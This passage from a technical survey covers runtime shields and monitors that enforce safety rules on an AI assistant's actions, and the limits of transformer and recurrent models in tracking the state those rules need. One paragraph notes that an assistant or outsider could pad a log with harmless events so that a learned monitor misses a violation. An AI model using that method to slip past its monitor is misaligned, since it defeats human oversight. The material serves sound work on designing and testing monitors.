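| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | not reported | The score did not change, and the shielded agent broke no rule |

The shields in these tests had accurate information. The environment model was exact in both grids. In *Seaquest*, the agent received only screen images, while the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A shield that had to infer these facts from the images could have made labelling errors, and the test did not measure their effect.

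### Changing the output as little as possible

Bloem and colleagues require the shield to change an output only when a violation would otherwise become unavoidable, and to change as little as possible. Without these requirements, a shield for the traffic lights could satisfy every rule by keeping both roads on red forever, which would discard everything useful that the controller does, such as adapting to traffic.

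When the controller makes a mistake, a k-stabilising shield may change the controller's outputs for at most k consecutive steps, starting with the step of the mistake. If the controller makes another mistake during this recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but without regard to how closely its outputs match the controller's.

The traffic lights have three rules. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. Suppose the farm road has green and a faulty controller switches directly to green for the highway. The shield shows red for both roads instead. It then has to choose the state from which to continue checking the controller, because the intended output may have been green for the farm road or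 red for both.

The shield keeps track of both possibilities. If the controller's next output is again green for the highway, that output is legal only under the second possibility, so the shield adopts that possibility and passes the output on. In this case the shield has changed one output. If it had kept the farm road on green at the first step, it would have had to change the next output as well.

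For some rules, no value of k is enough. Suppose a rule requires the system to output either A forever or B forever, and the controller first outputs C. If the shield replaces C with A, the controller may output B from then on. This would have been acceptable if the shield had chosen B, but now the shield must overrule every later output. The same problem arises if the shield chooses B and the controller then outputs A forever. Bloem and colleagues give a method that detects such cases.

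*Shield Synthesis* assumes that mistakes are rare. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (Pandya and Wakankar, 2020) reports that Wu and colleagues criticised k-stabilising shields for handling bursts of errors badly. Wu's team proposed a shield that makes the smallest possible change at each step, however many errors occur. Pandya and Wakankar extend this to minimise the expected number of changes over a chosen number of future steps. Bloem and colleagues had also described a variant of their shield that starts a new recovery period after a second mistake instead of entering the fail-safe mode.

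A correction can also leave the controller with a false record of what happened. Bloem and colleagues tested a shield on a faulty bus arbiter, a circuit that controls which part of a chip may use a shared connection. The arbiter started a transfer too early and the shield blocked it, but the arbiter continued as if the transfer were under way. The arbiter and the shield agreed again only when the blocked transfer would have ended. Our assistant could make the same kind of mistake if a shield replaced one of its tool calls without reporting the change.

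### How the cost grows

The shield for the traffic lights took a fraction of a second to compute and came out as a small circuit with 5 one-bit memory cells and 41 logic gates. Larger sets of rules cost much more. If n is the number of states in the automaton for all the rules together, and nothing is known in advance about the controller, Bloem and colleagues bound the computing time by a multiple of

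k² · 2²ⁿ · n²

The exponential factor comes from tracking every set of states that the controller might have meant to reach.

The time needed to synthesise a shield for the bus arbiter varied widely with the combination of rules. One combination gave an automaton with 12 states and three outputs, and synthesis took 0.1 seconds. Another, with 18 states and four outputs, took 242 seconds. A third had only 12 states but seven outputs, and the program had not finished after an hour. Longer deadlines can also slow synthesis and enlarge the circuit. For one standard rule pattern, extending the deadline from 12 to 16 steps raised the time from 5.4 to 377 seconds and the circuit size from 2,901 to 13,140 gates.

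Bloem and colleagues argue that a system usually has only a few critical rules, most of them simple. They also point out that the computation needed to synthesise a shield does not depend on the size of the controller, since synthesis does not examine the controller's internals. This makes shields attractive for large neural networks, which nobody can analyse completely. But a long list of interacting rules can still make synthesis infeasible.

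### Enforcers that also edit inputs

The shields described so far change only the controller's outputs. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) describes an enforcer that can also change the inputs. At each step, the enforcer reads the input and replaces it if no output could make it acceptable. The program then reacts to the resulting input, and the enforcer checks the program's output and replaces it if necessary before releasing it.

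Besides soundness and transparency, Pinisetty and colleagues require the enforcer to release exactly one event for each event it receives, so it cannot delay or drop events. It must also finalise the input before the program reacts, and it cannot take back an event it has released.

Such an enforcer exists if and only if every state except "violation" has at least one combination of input and output that avoids "violation". If some states have no such combination, an algorithm can merge them with "violation" and repeat until none remain. This sometimes produces a stricter rule that an enforcer can handle. The procedure resembles the computation of a winning region, but it requires a safe output for only one input per state, whereas a shield needs one for every input.

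The weaker condition is enough because the enforcer may replace the input, but replacing a reading does not change the quantity it measures. In the tank, an enforcer could satisfy the rule by changing a reading of 100 litres to 99 while the water overflowed. Editing inputs makes more sense when the reading is probably wrong. Pinisetty and colleagues mention sensors that have failed or that an intruder has attacked.

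The enforcers run quickly. Pinisetty and colleagues measured nine programs of up to 314 lines, with at most three rules each, on a 1 GHz embedded processor. The enforcer increased the average time per step by 12% to 39%. For a pacemaker connected to a simulated faulty heart, the time rose from 9.2 to 10.3 microseconds.

### When every action carries some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however small the probability. In a Markov decision process with a small chance of failure in almost every state, this may rule out most actions. Sometimes no policy (a way of choosing actions) can avoid all risk. Designers may then accept a limit such as "the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most 0.2". A shield for such a limit is not sound in our earlier sense, because some bad prefixes may still take effect.

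One existing type, the δ-shield, compares each action with the safest one available in the same state. It blocks the action if the probability of eventually reaching a bad state is too much higher. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this does not guarantee any limit on that probability over the whole run.

One of their examples has three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a cautious action with no risk or a risky one that fails with probability 0.1. The last stage fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. One risky choice gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is within a limit of 0.2, but two give 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which exceeds it. At either of the first two stages, a risky choice followed by caution raises the remaining risk from 0.1 to 0.19. A δ-shield has no memory of earlier choices, so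 it treats the risky action the same way at both stages. It either allows both risky actions, which lets the total risk exceed the limit, or blocks both, which is stricter than necessary.

Remembering past choices solves this example, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always enforce the limit and also leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two rooms, each offering a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of death is 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one room is acceptable, but one that chooses it in both always kills the agent. During a run the shield observes only one room and has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. Allowing the fatal action in both rooms would break the limit, while blocking it in either room would interfere with an acceptable policy. A similar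 example exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. With a limit of 0, the classical shield meets both requirements.

A designer can still choose which acceptable policies to allow. Heck and colleagues start from the classical shield and go through a log of situations and proposed actions, adding a permission only if the worst policy that the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The order of the log affects the result. In the coin example, the shield might first allow the fatal action in one room and then have to block it in the other. The shield can also grow while the agent is working, but it can add permissions only between runs, because a change during a run can let an unsafe policy through.

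In experiments, a version of the δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 tabulated combinations of task, agent and limit. In one drone-delivery task with a limit of 0.2, a reward-seeking agent without a shield reached a bad state with probability 0.240.

| Shield | Probability of a bad state | Share of proposed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0 | 20.7% |
| δ-shield | 0.240 | 100% |
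| Built from a log | 0.200 | 65.6% |
| Grown between runs | 0.160 | 53.8% |

The gain depends on the agent. When the agent chose actions at random in the same task, the classical shield and the one built from a log both allowed 72.2%. The new shields also need much more memory, though never more than 500 MB in these tests. Their guarantee assumes that the designer knows the exact probabilities of the whole process.

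### Computing the shield during the run

A shield computed in advance has to cover every combination of state and action, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents or variables. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) avoid most of this work by analysing only the situations the agent may soon reach.

Könighofer and colleagues' method uses the time between decisions to assess the risks of the next one. A service robot that enters a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the other end. Meanwhile, the shield calculates where the other robots might be by then. For each route that the robot could take next, it computes the smallest achievable probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the routes whose risk is too far above that of the safest one.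 They tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, in which players must decide quickly and the number of possible positions is very large.

This reduces the computation needed for the analysis, but the shield still needs a model that gives probabilities for the other robots' choices. It also weakens the guarantee, because the shield cannot detect danger beyond the fixed number of steps. If a car needs a hundred metres to stop, an analysis that covers fifty does not protect it. Heck and colleagues' objection to δ-shields applies here too, because the shield compares each route only with the safest alternative. Each decision may look acceptable while the risk over the whole run exceeds any limit the designer intended.

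## Whether a sequence model can keep track of the state a rule needs

The automata and shields described so far store their state explicitly and update it from a table. A learned model that gives the verdict itself has to compute the state from the history, using its weights. This works only if some setting of the weights implements the rule's automaton and training finds such a setting. Proofs about idealised models can show whether suitable weights exist, but whether training finds them mostly has to be tested by experiment.

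A transformer can be capable of computing the state a rule needs but fail to learn it in training. To enforce the toggle rule, a monitor needs to track parity, meaning whether the number of toggles is even or odd. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, note that Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity, whereas Bhattamishra and colleagues found in experiments that transformers do not learn it.

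### The login rule as a single attention step

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each event and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, an attention head scores the events that a given event may draw on and retrieves information from those with high scores. A small feed-forward network then combines this information with the event's own numbers.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin study an idealised transformer with the following properties:

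- Attention is hard, so a head retrieves information from exactly one event, the one with the highest score. If several events tie, it takes either the earliest or the latest.
- Masking is strict, so an event can draw on the events before it but not on itself.
- The model has no position embeddings, which are numbers that encode where in the sequence an event stands.
- The layers and weights stay the same for histories of every length.

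They prove that such a transformer can recognise a set of traces if and only if a formula of linear temporal logic defines that set. (Their model may also include heads that draw on later events, but they show that a monitor loses nothing by doing without them.)

The operator "since" shows how the translation works. To evaluate "p since q" in its strict version, a head finds the latest earlier event at which q holds or p fails, and retrieves whether q holds there. In the login rule, p is "no logout" and q is "login", which gives

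openᵢ = whether event j is a login, where j is the latest login or logout before event i

If there is no such event, the session is closed. The feed-forward network refuses event i if it is a read and openᵢ is false. In the run of eight events in the first section, the head retrieves the logout at step 4 for the read at step 6, so the monitor refuses that read. For the read at step 8, the head retrieves the login at step 7. One attention step is enough however long ago the login happened, whereas the automaton updates its state at every event between the login and the read.

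Nested operators need more layers. For the cooling-off rule, the first layer checks whether the previous event was a read. The second layer retrieves the first layer's result for the previous event, which shows whether the event two steps back was a read. The transfer rule needs three layers. The first marks every transfer that follows another transfer, the second marks every transfer that follows a marked one, and the third finds the fourth transfer in the same way. The revocation rule needs only one layer, which checks for any earlier revoke.

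The converse holds because hard attention copies one of finitely many lists of numbers and never averages them. Each number in the transformer therefore has only finitely many possible values, and a formula can describe when each value occurs.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin prove that each additional layer lets a model express more rules. We can adapt their example to a rule that limits the number of transfers between two logins. Raising the limit by one then requires one more layer, so no fixed number of layers works for every limit.

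Strict masking, which stops an event from attending to itself, also matters. Standard transformers don't use it, and without position embeddings they can't distinguish one event from several identical events in a row. Such a model must give "read, login, send" and "read, login, login, send" the same verdict, although only the first trace breaks the cooling-off rule. Position embeddings can solve this problem. If they mark positions alternately as odd and even, the latest event with the opposite mark is always the previous one.

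### Why the toggle rule falls outside

No formula of linear temporal logic defines the toggle rule, so by the theorem no transformer of this kind can implement it. We can also see this directly. Suppose the history consists of n toggles and the assistant then proposes a read. All the toggles start with the same numbers. In the first layer, the first toggle has no earlier toggle to retrieve information from, while every later toggle retrieves the same information, so only the first can differ from the rest. After two layers, at most the first two toggles can differ, and after k layers, at most the first k.

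Once the number of toggles, n, reaches the number of layers, another toggle adds only another copy of numbers that the monitor could already retrieve at the read. The verdict on the read therefore stays the same, although the rule requires it to change with every toggle. A six-layer monitor must give the wrong verdict after either six or seven toggles.

Position embeddings help with parity if every event so far was a toggle, because the parity then follows from the position of the read. Once other events are mixed in, the position no longer helps. Yang, Chiang and Angluin prove that embeddings made of sine and cosine waves with rational frequencies make some further rules expressible, but parity isn't among them. These embeddings resemble those of the original transformer.

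### Soft attention and the precision of numbers

Real transformers use soft attention, in which a head takes a weighted average over all the events it can attend to. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) reports a result by Li and Cotterell on soft-attention transformers with strict masking, no position embeddings and a fixed number of bits for each number. These transformers can express exactly the rules that need no temporal operator except "once".

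Jerad and colleagues prove that hard attention has the same limit if it always resolves ties in favour of the earliest event. It can detect whether an event has happened, but it can't locate the most recent occurrence. This seriously limits a monitor because the login rule depends on whether the most recent session event was a login or a logout.

Equivalently, these transformers can implement only automata that never return to a state after leaving it. They can implement the transfer and revoke rules, because the transfer count only goes up and a revoke is permanent. They cannot implement the login, cooling-off or toggle rules, because a session can reopen after closing, a cooling-off period can begin again after ending, and a toggle can switch back.

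The exact limit depends on how the hardware does arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nowak and colleagues in which soft attention can recognise some further rules if floating-point numbers are added from left to right. Jerad and colleagues suggest that position encodings that favour recent events may also help in practice, because they approximate attention to the latest event.

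Transformers can implement still more rules when their numbers are more precise. The same 2026 paper proves that an eight-layer transformer can implement the toggle rule if its attention averages equally over all the events with the highest score and the number of bits in its numbers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the history's length. One head averages over the whole history to obtain the number of toggles, and later layers compute the remainder after division by two.

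A deployed model, however, stores each number in a fixed number of bits. In a history of a million events, one more toggle changes the share of toggles by one part in a million. A 16-bit number near one half cannot represent a difference that small.

### Recurrent networks and state-space models

A recurrent network carries a state from event to event, so it can store the automaton's state directly. State-space models and other linear recurrent networks can update their state only by multiplying it by a matrix and adding new numbers. Some versions of this restriction make the toggle rule difficult or impossible to track.

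A recent example is Gated DeltaNet. Leaving out its gate, which can shrink the stored numbers, its update is

Sₜ = (I − βkkᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βkvᵀ

Here S is a table of stored numbers, k selects an entry, v is a new value and β sets the strength of the update. The network computes k, v and β from the current event. If β is 0, the table stays the same, and if β is 1, the new value replaces the selected entry. For the login rule, the network can therefore write "open" at a login, write "closed" at a logout, and set β to 0 for every other event.

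For the toggle rule, setting β to 2 and v to 0 reverses the sign of the selected entry, so a positive entry can mean "unlocked" and a negative one "locked". The sign can't be reversed this way if the designer limits β to at most 1. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, Merrill and colleagues proved that with β up to 2, a Gated DeltaNet with a fixed number of bits can implement every finite automaton. The proof adds a fixed sequence of symbols before the input.

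With β limited to 1, the paper proves that the network can still implement every rule that linear temporal logic can express. Grazzi and colleagues had proved that the network cannot compute parity in this case, but they assumed exact arithmetic. The newer paper avoids this limit by using rounding errors. In one of its examples, every toggle multiplies two stored numbers by the same matrix. With rounding to two decimal places, this turns (0.12, 0.15) into (0.11, 0.16), and the next toggle turns them back. In exact arithmetic, the second multiplication would change nothing. A monitor that tracked toggles this way could fail if moved to hardware that rounds differently.

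The table applies these theorems to our five rules.

| Rule | Hard attention, strict masking, no position embeddings | Soft attention, strict masking, fixed precision, no position embeddings | Averaging attention, precision grows with length | Gated DeltaNet, fixed precision, β up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login rule | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Revocation rule | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Transfer rule | yes | yes | yes | yes |
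| Toggle rule | no | no | yes | yes |
| Cooling-off rule | yes | no | yes | yes |

### Writing the state out

The limits above apply to transformers that give their verdict in a single pass. A language model can also write intermediate text and read it back before it answers. Yang, Chiang and Angluin cite proofs by Pérez and colleagues and by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers with averaging attention can solve every decision problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of intermediate steps may grow polynomially with the length of the input. These problems include far more than those a finite automaton can solve.

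Our rules need much less. After each event, the model could write "locked" or "unlocked". The next state depends only on the last word written and the new event, so the model never has to count a long series of toggles. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) point out that this approach amounts to the solution a recurrent network would use. They did not test it, but they cite earlier work in which it helped models learn long computations.

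The model still has to find the last word it wrote. Li and Cotterell's result implies that soft attention with fixed precision cannot do this without positional information. If the model writes a wrong word, the error also persists under the toggle rule, as any miscount would, whereas the next login or logout would correct it under the login rule.

If something else has already labelled the events, a designer has little reason to have the model track the state, because ordinary software can store it and update it from the transition table without making mistakes.

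### The flip-flop experiments

Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them. *Exposing Attention Glitches* tests this on a task close to the login rule. Each sequence pairs instructions with bits. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" comes with an irrelevant bit, and after "read" the model must output the bit from the most recent write. If writing 1 represents a login and writing 0 a logout, the correct output after a read indicates whether the session is open. Engineers call a device that stores one bit this way a flip-flop.

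All sequences had 512 symbols, or 256 pairs. In the training data, 80% of the instructions were "ignore". Liu and colleagues tested the models on similar data and on two mixtures that were rare in training.

| Test data | Write | Read | Ignore | Sequences | Reads tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 1,000 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 1% | 1% | 98% | 100,000 | 353,875 |
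| Dense | 45% | 45% | 10% | 3,000 | 345,781 |

The transformers ranged from 46,000 to 101 million weights. The standard model, with six layers and 19 million weights, was trained 500 times from different random starting points. On data similar to the training data, the transformers made no errors, except in a few runs where training had not converged. On the sparse and dense data, they made sporadic errors, at a rate that varied considerably between runs and even between different points in the same run.

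The comparison model was an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, with one layer and 133,000 weights. It was trained on a twentieth of the training data and made no errors on the test data in any of 100 runs.

Liu and colleagues tried many ways to repair the transformers and trained more than 10,000 of them. Penalising spread-out attention reduced errors about tenfold. Randomly dropping part of the input representation during training reduced errors on sparse sequences about a hundredfold. Making the model larger did not reliably help.

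The best remedy was to include sparse and dense sequences in the training data. In 6 of 25 runs with this mixture, the model made no errors in testing. Even so, a model that passes about 700,000 reads may still have an error rate of a few in a million.

### Why the transformers made errors

Liu and colleagues argue that relying only on recent events does not fully explain the transformers' errors. The models also made errors on dense sequences, where the last write was usually close by, and they answered most reads on sparse sequences correctly, even when the last write was far away.

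Another possible cause is that soft attention becomes diluted in long sequences. Suppose the correct event's score exceeds every other score by 10. Among n events, its share of the attention is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

The relevant event gets 96% of the attention in a history of a thousand events but only 18% in a history of a hundred thousand. Training can increase the difference between its score and the others, but any fixed weights limit that difference, so a long enough history will still dilute the attention.

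Harder attention would prevent dilution, but it can select the wrong event. To find the latest write, a head has to combine an event's type with its position. Liu and colleagues show for a simple one-layer model that the weights must meet an exact condition, or the head may attend strongly to the wrong position. They observed this in a sequence of 834 symbols with only two writes. The head attended to the latest write early in the sequence, but near the end it attended only to recent reads, which contain no useful information.

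Later work changes the attention mechanism. *TRA* (2025) attributes failures on long sequences to a conflict between information about content and position, and uses the flip-flop task to test a new mechanism. *PaTH Attention* (2025) proves that for any n, a two-layer transformer with PaTH attention can solve the task on all inputs up to length n with accuracy above 1 − 1/n¹⁰⁰. But the required precision grows with the logarithm of n, so the theorem does not provide one fixed model for runs of every length. It also does not show that training would find these weights.

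### Histories longer than those in training

The flip-flop tests changed the mixture of events but kept the length at 512 symbols. A monitor on an open-ended run also has to handle histories longer than any in its training data, an ability called length generalisation.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, study which finite automata allow transformers to generalise to longer inputs. They give an algorithm that decides whether a given automaton can be written as a program in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. Huang and colleagues had shown that transformers can generalise to longer inputs on every task that a C-RASP program can solve, and experiments suggest that they usually fail to do so on other tasks.

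Transformers can generalise very differently on two tasks whose automata have nearly the same structure. This happened in an experiment that compared sequences made of the blocks "ab" and "aabb" with sequences made of "ab" and "bbaa". The models were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 150.

C-RASP can express every automaton that never returns to a state it has left, including those for the revocation and transfer rules. It can't express a flip-flop, which the login rule needs, or parity, which the toggle rule needs. We should therefore expect transformers to have trouble with the login and toggle rules on long histories, even if they learn both rules perfectly at the training length.

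Experiments with parity support this. According to *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), a transformer learned parity up to the training length but not beyond it. Recurrent networks whose update depends on their current state solved the task up to length 1,000 with every random seed. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) trained six models on three state-tracking tasks with sequences of 16 symbols. On sequences of 64 symbols, two recurrent networks with exact transitions kept accuracy above 0.96 on every task. The other four models, including a transformer and the state-space model Mamba, fell to between 0.48 and 0.93, depending on the task.

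Training on many lengths is a natural remedy, but *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that transformers, which learn state tracking fairly efficiently at one fixed length, need far more data to learn it at several. Even the simplest rules can be slow to learn. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) examines a model that decides whether a given symbol has occurred, as the revocation rule requires. One attention layer can express this, but the attention weights can be slower to train than the output weights.

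Another approach is to apply the same transformer layers repeatedly. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that this can extend the range of lengths a model handles, especially when the layers are repeated more times for longer inputs. But accuracy still approaches chance on much longer sequences.

### Results for recent language models

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* introduces StateBench, a benchmark with much longer sequences. Each task is to compute the final values of 2 to 16 variables after a series of updates. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, and the first three resemble our rules. The researchers trained models with 275 million weights on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000 updates.

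| Kind of update | Similar rule | Transformers trained on the task | Gated DeltaNets trained on the task | Frontier models without special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A variable keeps its first value | Revocation rule | Errors beyond the training length | Correct up to 64,000 updates | Strong |
| A new value replaces the old one | Login rule | Errors beyond the training length | Correct up to 64,000 updates | Strong |
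| A number is added to the old value, with wrap-around | Toggle rule | Errors beyond the training length | Correct up to 64,000 updates | Chance level on long inputs |
| Two variables swap values | None | Errors even at the training length | Correct at the training length, errors beyond it | Chance level on long inputs |

Transformers with a common type of position encoding stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. Those without position encodings failed as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. They failed even on tasks in which variables keep their first value, although C-RASP covers such tasks. The theory may therefore predict better results than real training runs produce. Hybrid models, which combine attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, performed about as well as Gated DeltaNets alone.

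Gated DeltaNets with β limited to 1 also solved the addition tasks at every tested length. The paper's theorem about rounding makes this less surprising, but the experiment does not show whether the trained networks used rounding.

General training gave worse results than training on the task. Two open models with 7 billion weights, the transformer Olmo-3 and a hybrid version of it, reached only about 90% accuracy on tasks in which new values replace old ones, even with the best of six wordings of the same updates. Some small models scored near the maximum with one wording and near chance with another, so changing the format of an event log could affect a monitor's accuracy even if the events stayed the same.

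The frontier models in the test were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They did well when variables kept their values or received new ones, but their accuracy on the two harder levels fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text). In this benchmark, 10,000 tokens correspond to roughly 400 to 800 updates.

These results are much better than the earliest ones. In 2023, Liu and colleagues asked models with up to 20 billion weights to track a light switch as it was turned on and off between irrelevant events. The models became less accurate as the sequences grew. GPT-4 handled flip-flop sequences of up to 400 symbols but made errors at 1,000. Current models are more reliable on tasks like the login rule but still have difficulty with the toggle rule on long runs.

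### What an unbounded run requires

Good average accuracy isn't enough for a monitor that must be right on every prefix. If a theorem rules out an architecture for a rule, every setting of the weights fails on some history, and more training data can't change that. The designer can choose another architecture, let the model write out its state, or keep the state in ordinary software. The impossibility theorems above apply to idealised models, so a particular theorem may not cover a real transformer with different position encodings or arithmetic. In that case, the designer still needs separate evidence that the transformer works.

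A proof that suitable weights exist does not guarantee that training will find them. The proof also may not cover runs of unlimited length. If the required precision grows with the length of the history, a fixed model can be correct only up to some maximum length. For the login rule, a designer could force a logout at that length and start a new history with the session closed. This restart would not work for the revocation rule, because an earlier revoke must remain in force. The next section discusses the same problem when a revoke has dropped out of a transformer's context window.

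Anderson's objection to relying on tests applies especially here, because an assistant, or an outsider who influences it, may produce histories that were rare in the tests. Someone could fill the log with thousands of harmless events between a logout and a read, much like the sparse sequences on which the transformers failed. The LSTM made no errors, but Liu and colleagues tested it on sequences of 512 symbols and acknowledge that recurrent models may fail when the relevant event is extremely far back.

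Recurrent networks have one advantage on unbounded runs. A recurrent network with a fixed number of bits has finitely many states, so it is a finite automaton, though usually a huge one. An engineer can in principle compare it with the rule's automaton and establish that the two agree on histories of every length. A later section describes methods for doing this.

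## What a monitor loses when it sees only part of the history

The theorems and experiments on sequence models gave each model the whole history, but deployed monitors often receive only part of it. A log can outgrow a model's context window, an engineer may shorten it to save money, and some events may never reach the monitor. If two histories that require different verdicts leave the monitor with the same information, even a monitor that reasons perfectly cannot tell which verdict is correct.

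### When a view is sufficient

Write v(h) for the monitor's view after history h, and ha for h followed by event a. Call a history good if it is not a bad prefix. The monitor decides on each proposed event from the event and its current view alone. For a safety rule, such a monitor can be both sound and transparent if and only if the view meets this condition:

for all good histories h and h′ with v(h) = v(h′), and every event a, ha is good exactly when h′a is good.

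To see that the condition is necessary, suppose that h and h′ are good and have the same view, but ha is good and h′a is bad. Both h and h′ are beginnings of compliant runs, so a transparent monitor lets the system reach either one. Because the monitor has the same view in both cases, it makes the same decision about a. If it allows a, the bad prefix h′a can take effect. If it refuses a, it alters a compliant run that begins with ha.

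The condition is also sufficient. Suppose the monitor allows an event a whenever some good history h matches the current view and ha is also good. By the condition, a then leads to a good history from every good history with that view, including the actual one, so no bad prefix ever takes effect. The monitor also never refuses an event in a compliant run, because every such event leads to a good history.

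A monitor without access to a log must also compute each new view from the old view and the new event. For the transfer rule, a one-bit view that is 1 as long as another transfer is permitted meets the condition. But the bit is 1 after one transfer and also after two. A further transfer should leave it at 1 in the first case and set it to 0 in the second, and the bit alone does not determine which. The monitor therefore has to store the count.

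In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong calls the missing requirement the compatibility property: if v(h) = v(h′), then v(ha) = v(h′a) for every event a. He proves that a monitor whose view separates more histories can enforce more rules. Monitors range from those that see the full history to those with no memory, which can only ban certain events outright.

### Permissive and cautious monitors

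If the view fails the condition, the designer has to give up either soundness or transparency.

A permissive monitor allows an event if the event is acceptable after at least one compliant history that matches the view. Fong's general method for building a monitor from a rule and a view produces a permissive monitor. Such a monitor never blocks a compliant run, but it can let violations through.

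A cautious monitor allows an event only if it is acceptable after every good history that matches the view. The actual history is always one of these, so every event the monitor allows keeps the history good, and the monitor is sound. However, it falsely blocks any event that is acceptable after the actual history but not after some other good history that matches the view.

A cautious monitor considers only good histories, so it can use its earlier decisions as evidence. Suppose it enforces the revocation rule and has access only to recent events. If one of them is a send, no revoke can have come before it, because the monitor would have refused the send. The monitor therefore only has to check for a revoke after the send.

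Refusing an event when in doubt works if the refusal does no harm. Refusing a read, a send or a transfer cannot break any of our five rules. It can still annoy customers, though less so if the monitor asks for the missing fact. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a component that checks each change a customer-service agent proposes to make, on the principle that "missing context is not permission". If the policy depends on why a customer wants to cancel an order, the component asks for the reason. The answer does not authorise the cancellation. If the policy permits it, the component shows the customer the exact action and its consequences and asks for confirmation. Each confirmation covers one execution of that action.

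### Monitors that store a set of past events

Fong's shallow history automata store only the set of events that have occurred, not their order or how many times each occurred. After each event a, the stored set H becomes H ∪ {a}. The designer chooses which events each set permits, but not what the monitor stores.

A monitor that records only which events have occurred, not their order, can enforce several rules used in practice. Under the Chinese Wall policy, a consultant who has opened one company's files may not open a competitor's, so the monitor needs to know only which files the consultant has opened. Another policy bars a program from reading the user's files once it has opened a network connection.

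Fong shows what the set loses with a rule that permits only the sequences abcd and badc and their prefixes. After ab the next event must be c, and after ba it must be d, but both histories produce the same set, {a, b}. The view condition fails, so no shallow history automaton enforces this rule exactly.

Fong also considers a version that can erase events from the set, which gives the designer some choice about what to store. This version can enforce four of our five rules:

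- For the login rule, it erases "login" at every logout.
- For the toggle rule, it adds "toggle" at the first toggle, erases it at the second, and continues in this way.
- For the cooling-off rule, it erases everything else at each read and erases "read" two events later. The set is {read} immediately after a read and contains one more event a step later, so the monitor can time the erasure.
- The revocation rule needs no erasing.

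The monitor still cannot enforce the transfer rule. In a run that consists only of transfers, the set is either empty or {transfer}, so its two possible values cannot distinguish four counts.

The result also depends on what counts as an event. Fong points out that if every event carries its position in the sequence, a set of events such as (login, 1) and (logout, 2) preserves the full history. But such a set grows without limit.

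### Monitors with limited memory

Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi studied bounded history automata, which can store only a limited number of events. The effect of this limit depends on whether the monitor can select which events to keep.

Suppose first that the monitor must keep the latest k events. The view condition then holds exactly for rules that forbid certain blocks of at most k + 1 consecutive events, apart from special restrictions on how a run may begin. The cooling-off rule is one such rule, because it forbids a send immediately after a read or with exactly one event in between. In formal-language theory, sets of sequences defined by forbidden blocks are called strictly locally testable. They are among the locally testable properties, to which Talhi and his co-authors related their automata.

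If the monitor can choose which events to store, three are enough for any one of our five rules. For the revocation rule, it can keep the first revoke and discard everything else. For the login rule, it keeps the latest login or logout, and for the transfer rule, up to three transfers. The memory limit alone therefore causes little loss here, and most of the loss comes from always keeping the newest events, whatever the rule requires.

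The enforcer in *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement*, by Shankar, Rollet and colleagues, stores the full state of the rule's automaton and instead limits the buffer of events. Like the edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues, it can hold events back, but only k at a time. When the buffer overflows, the enforcer drops a stretch of held-back events whose removal leaves the automaton in the same state. If k is at least the number of states, such a stretch always exists, because a sequence of more than k events must visit some state twice.

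The buffer limit has no effect on our five rules, because the enforcer can release an acceptable event at once and suppress an unacceptable one, so the buffer stays empty. For other rules, dropping events can have serious consequences. Suppose the enforcer must hold back a read, a transfer and a send until an audit occurs, but has room for only three events when a fourth arrives. It can drop the transfer, because the automaton is waiting for an audit either way, but the customer's payment is then lost. Shankar and colleagues chose example applications in which repeating an event has no further effect, so losing a repetition does no harm.

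### The five rules under three views

The table compares the full automaton state with an unordered set of past events and a window of the latest k events. For each view that fails, it gives two good histories that look the same in that view and an event that is acceptable after only one of them.

| Rule | Full state | Unordered set | Last k events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login rule | sufficient | "login, logout" and "logout, login", then read | "login, k sends" and "logout, k sends", then read |
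| Revocation rule | sufficient | sufficient | "revoke, k reads" and "login, k reads", then send |
| Transfer rule | sufficient | "transfer" and "transfer, transfer, transfer", then transfer | "3 transfers, k reads" and "3 logins, k reads", then transfer |
| Toggle rule | sufficient | "toggle" and "toggle, toggle", then read | "toggle, k sends" and "login, k sends", then read |
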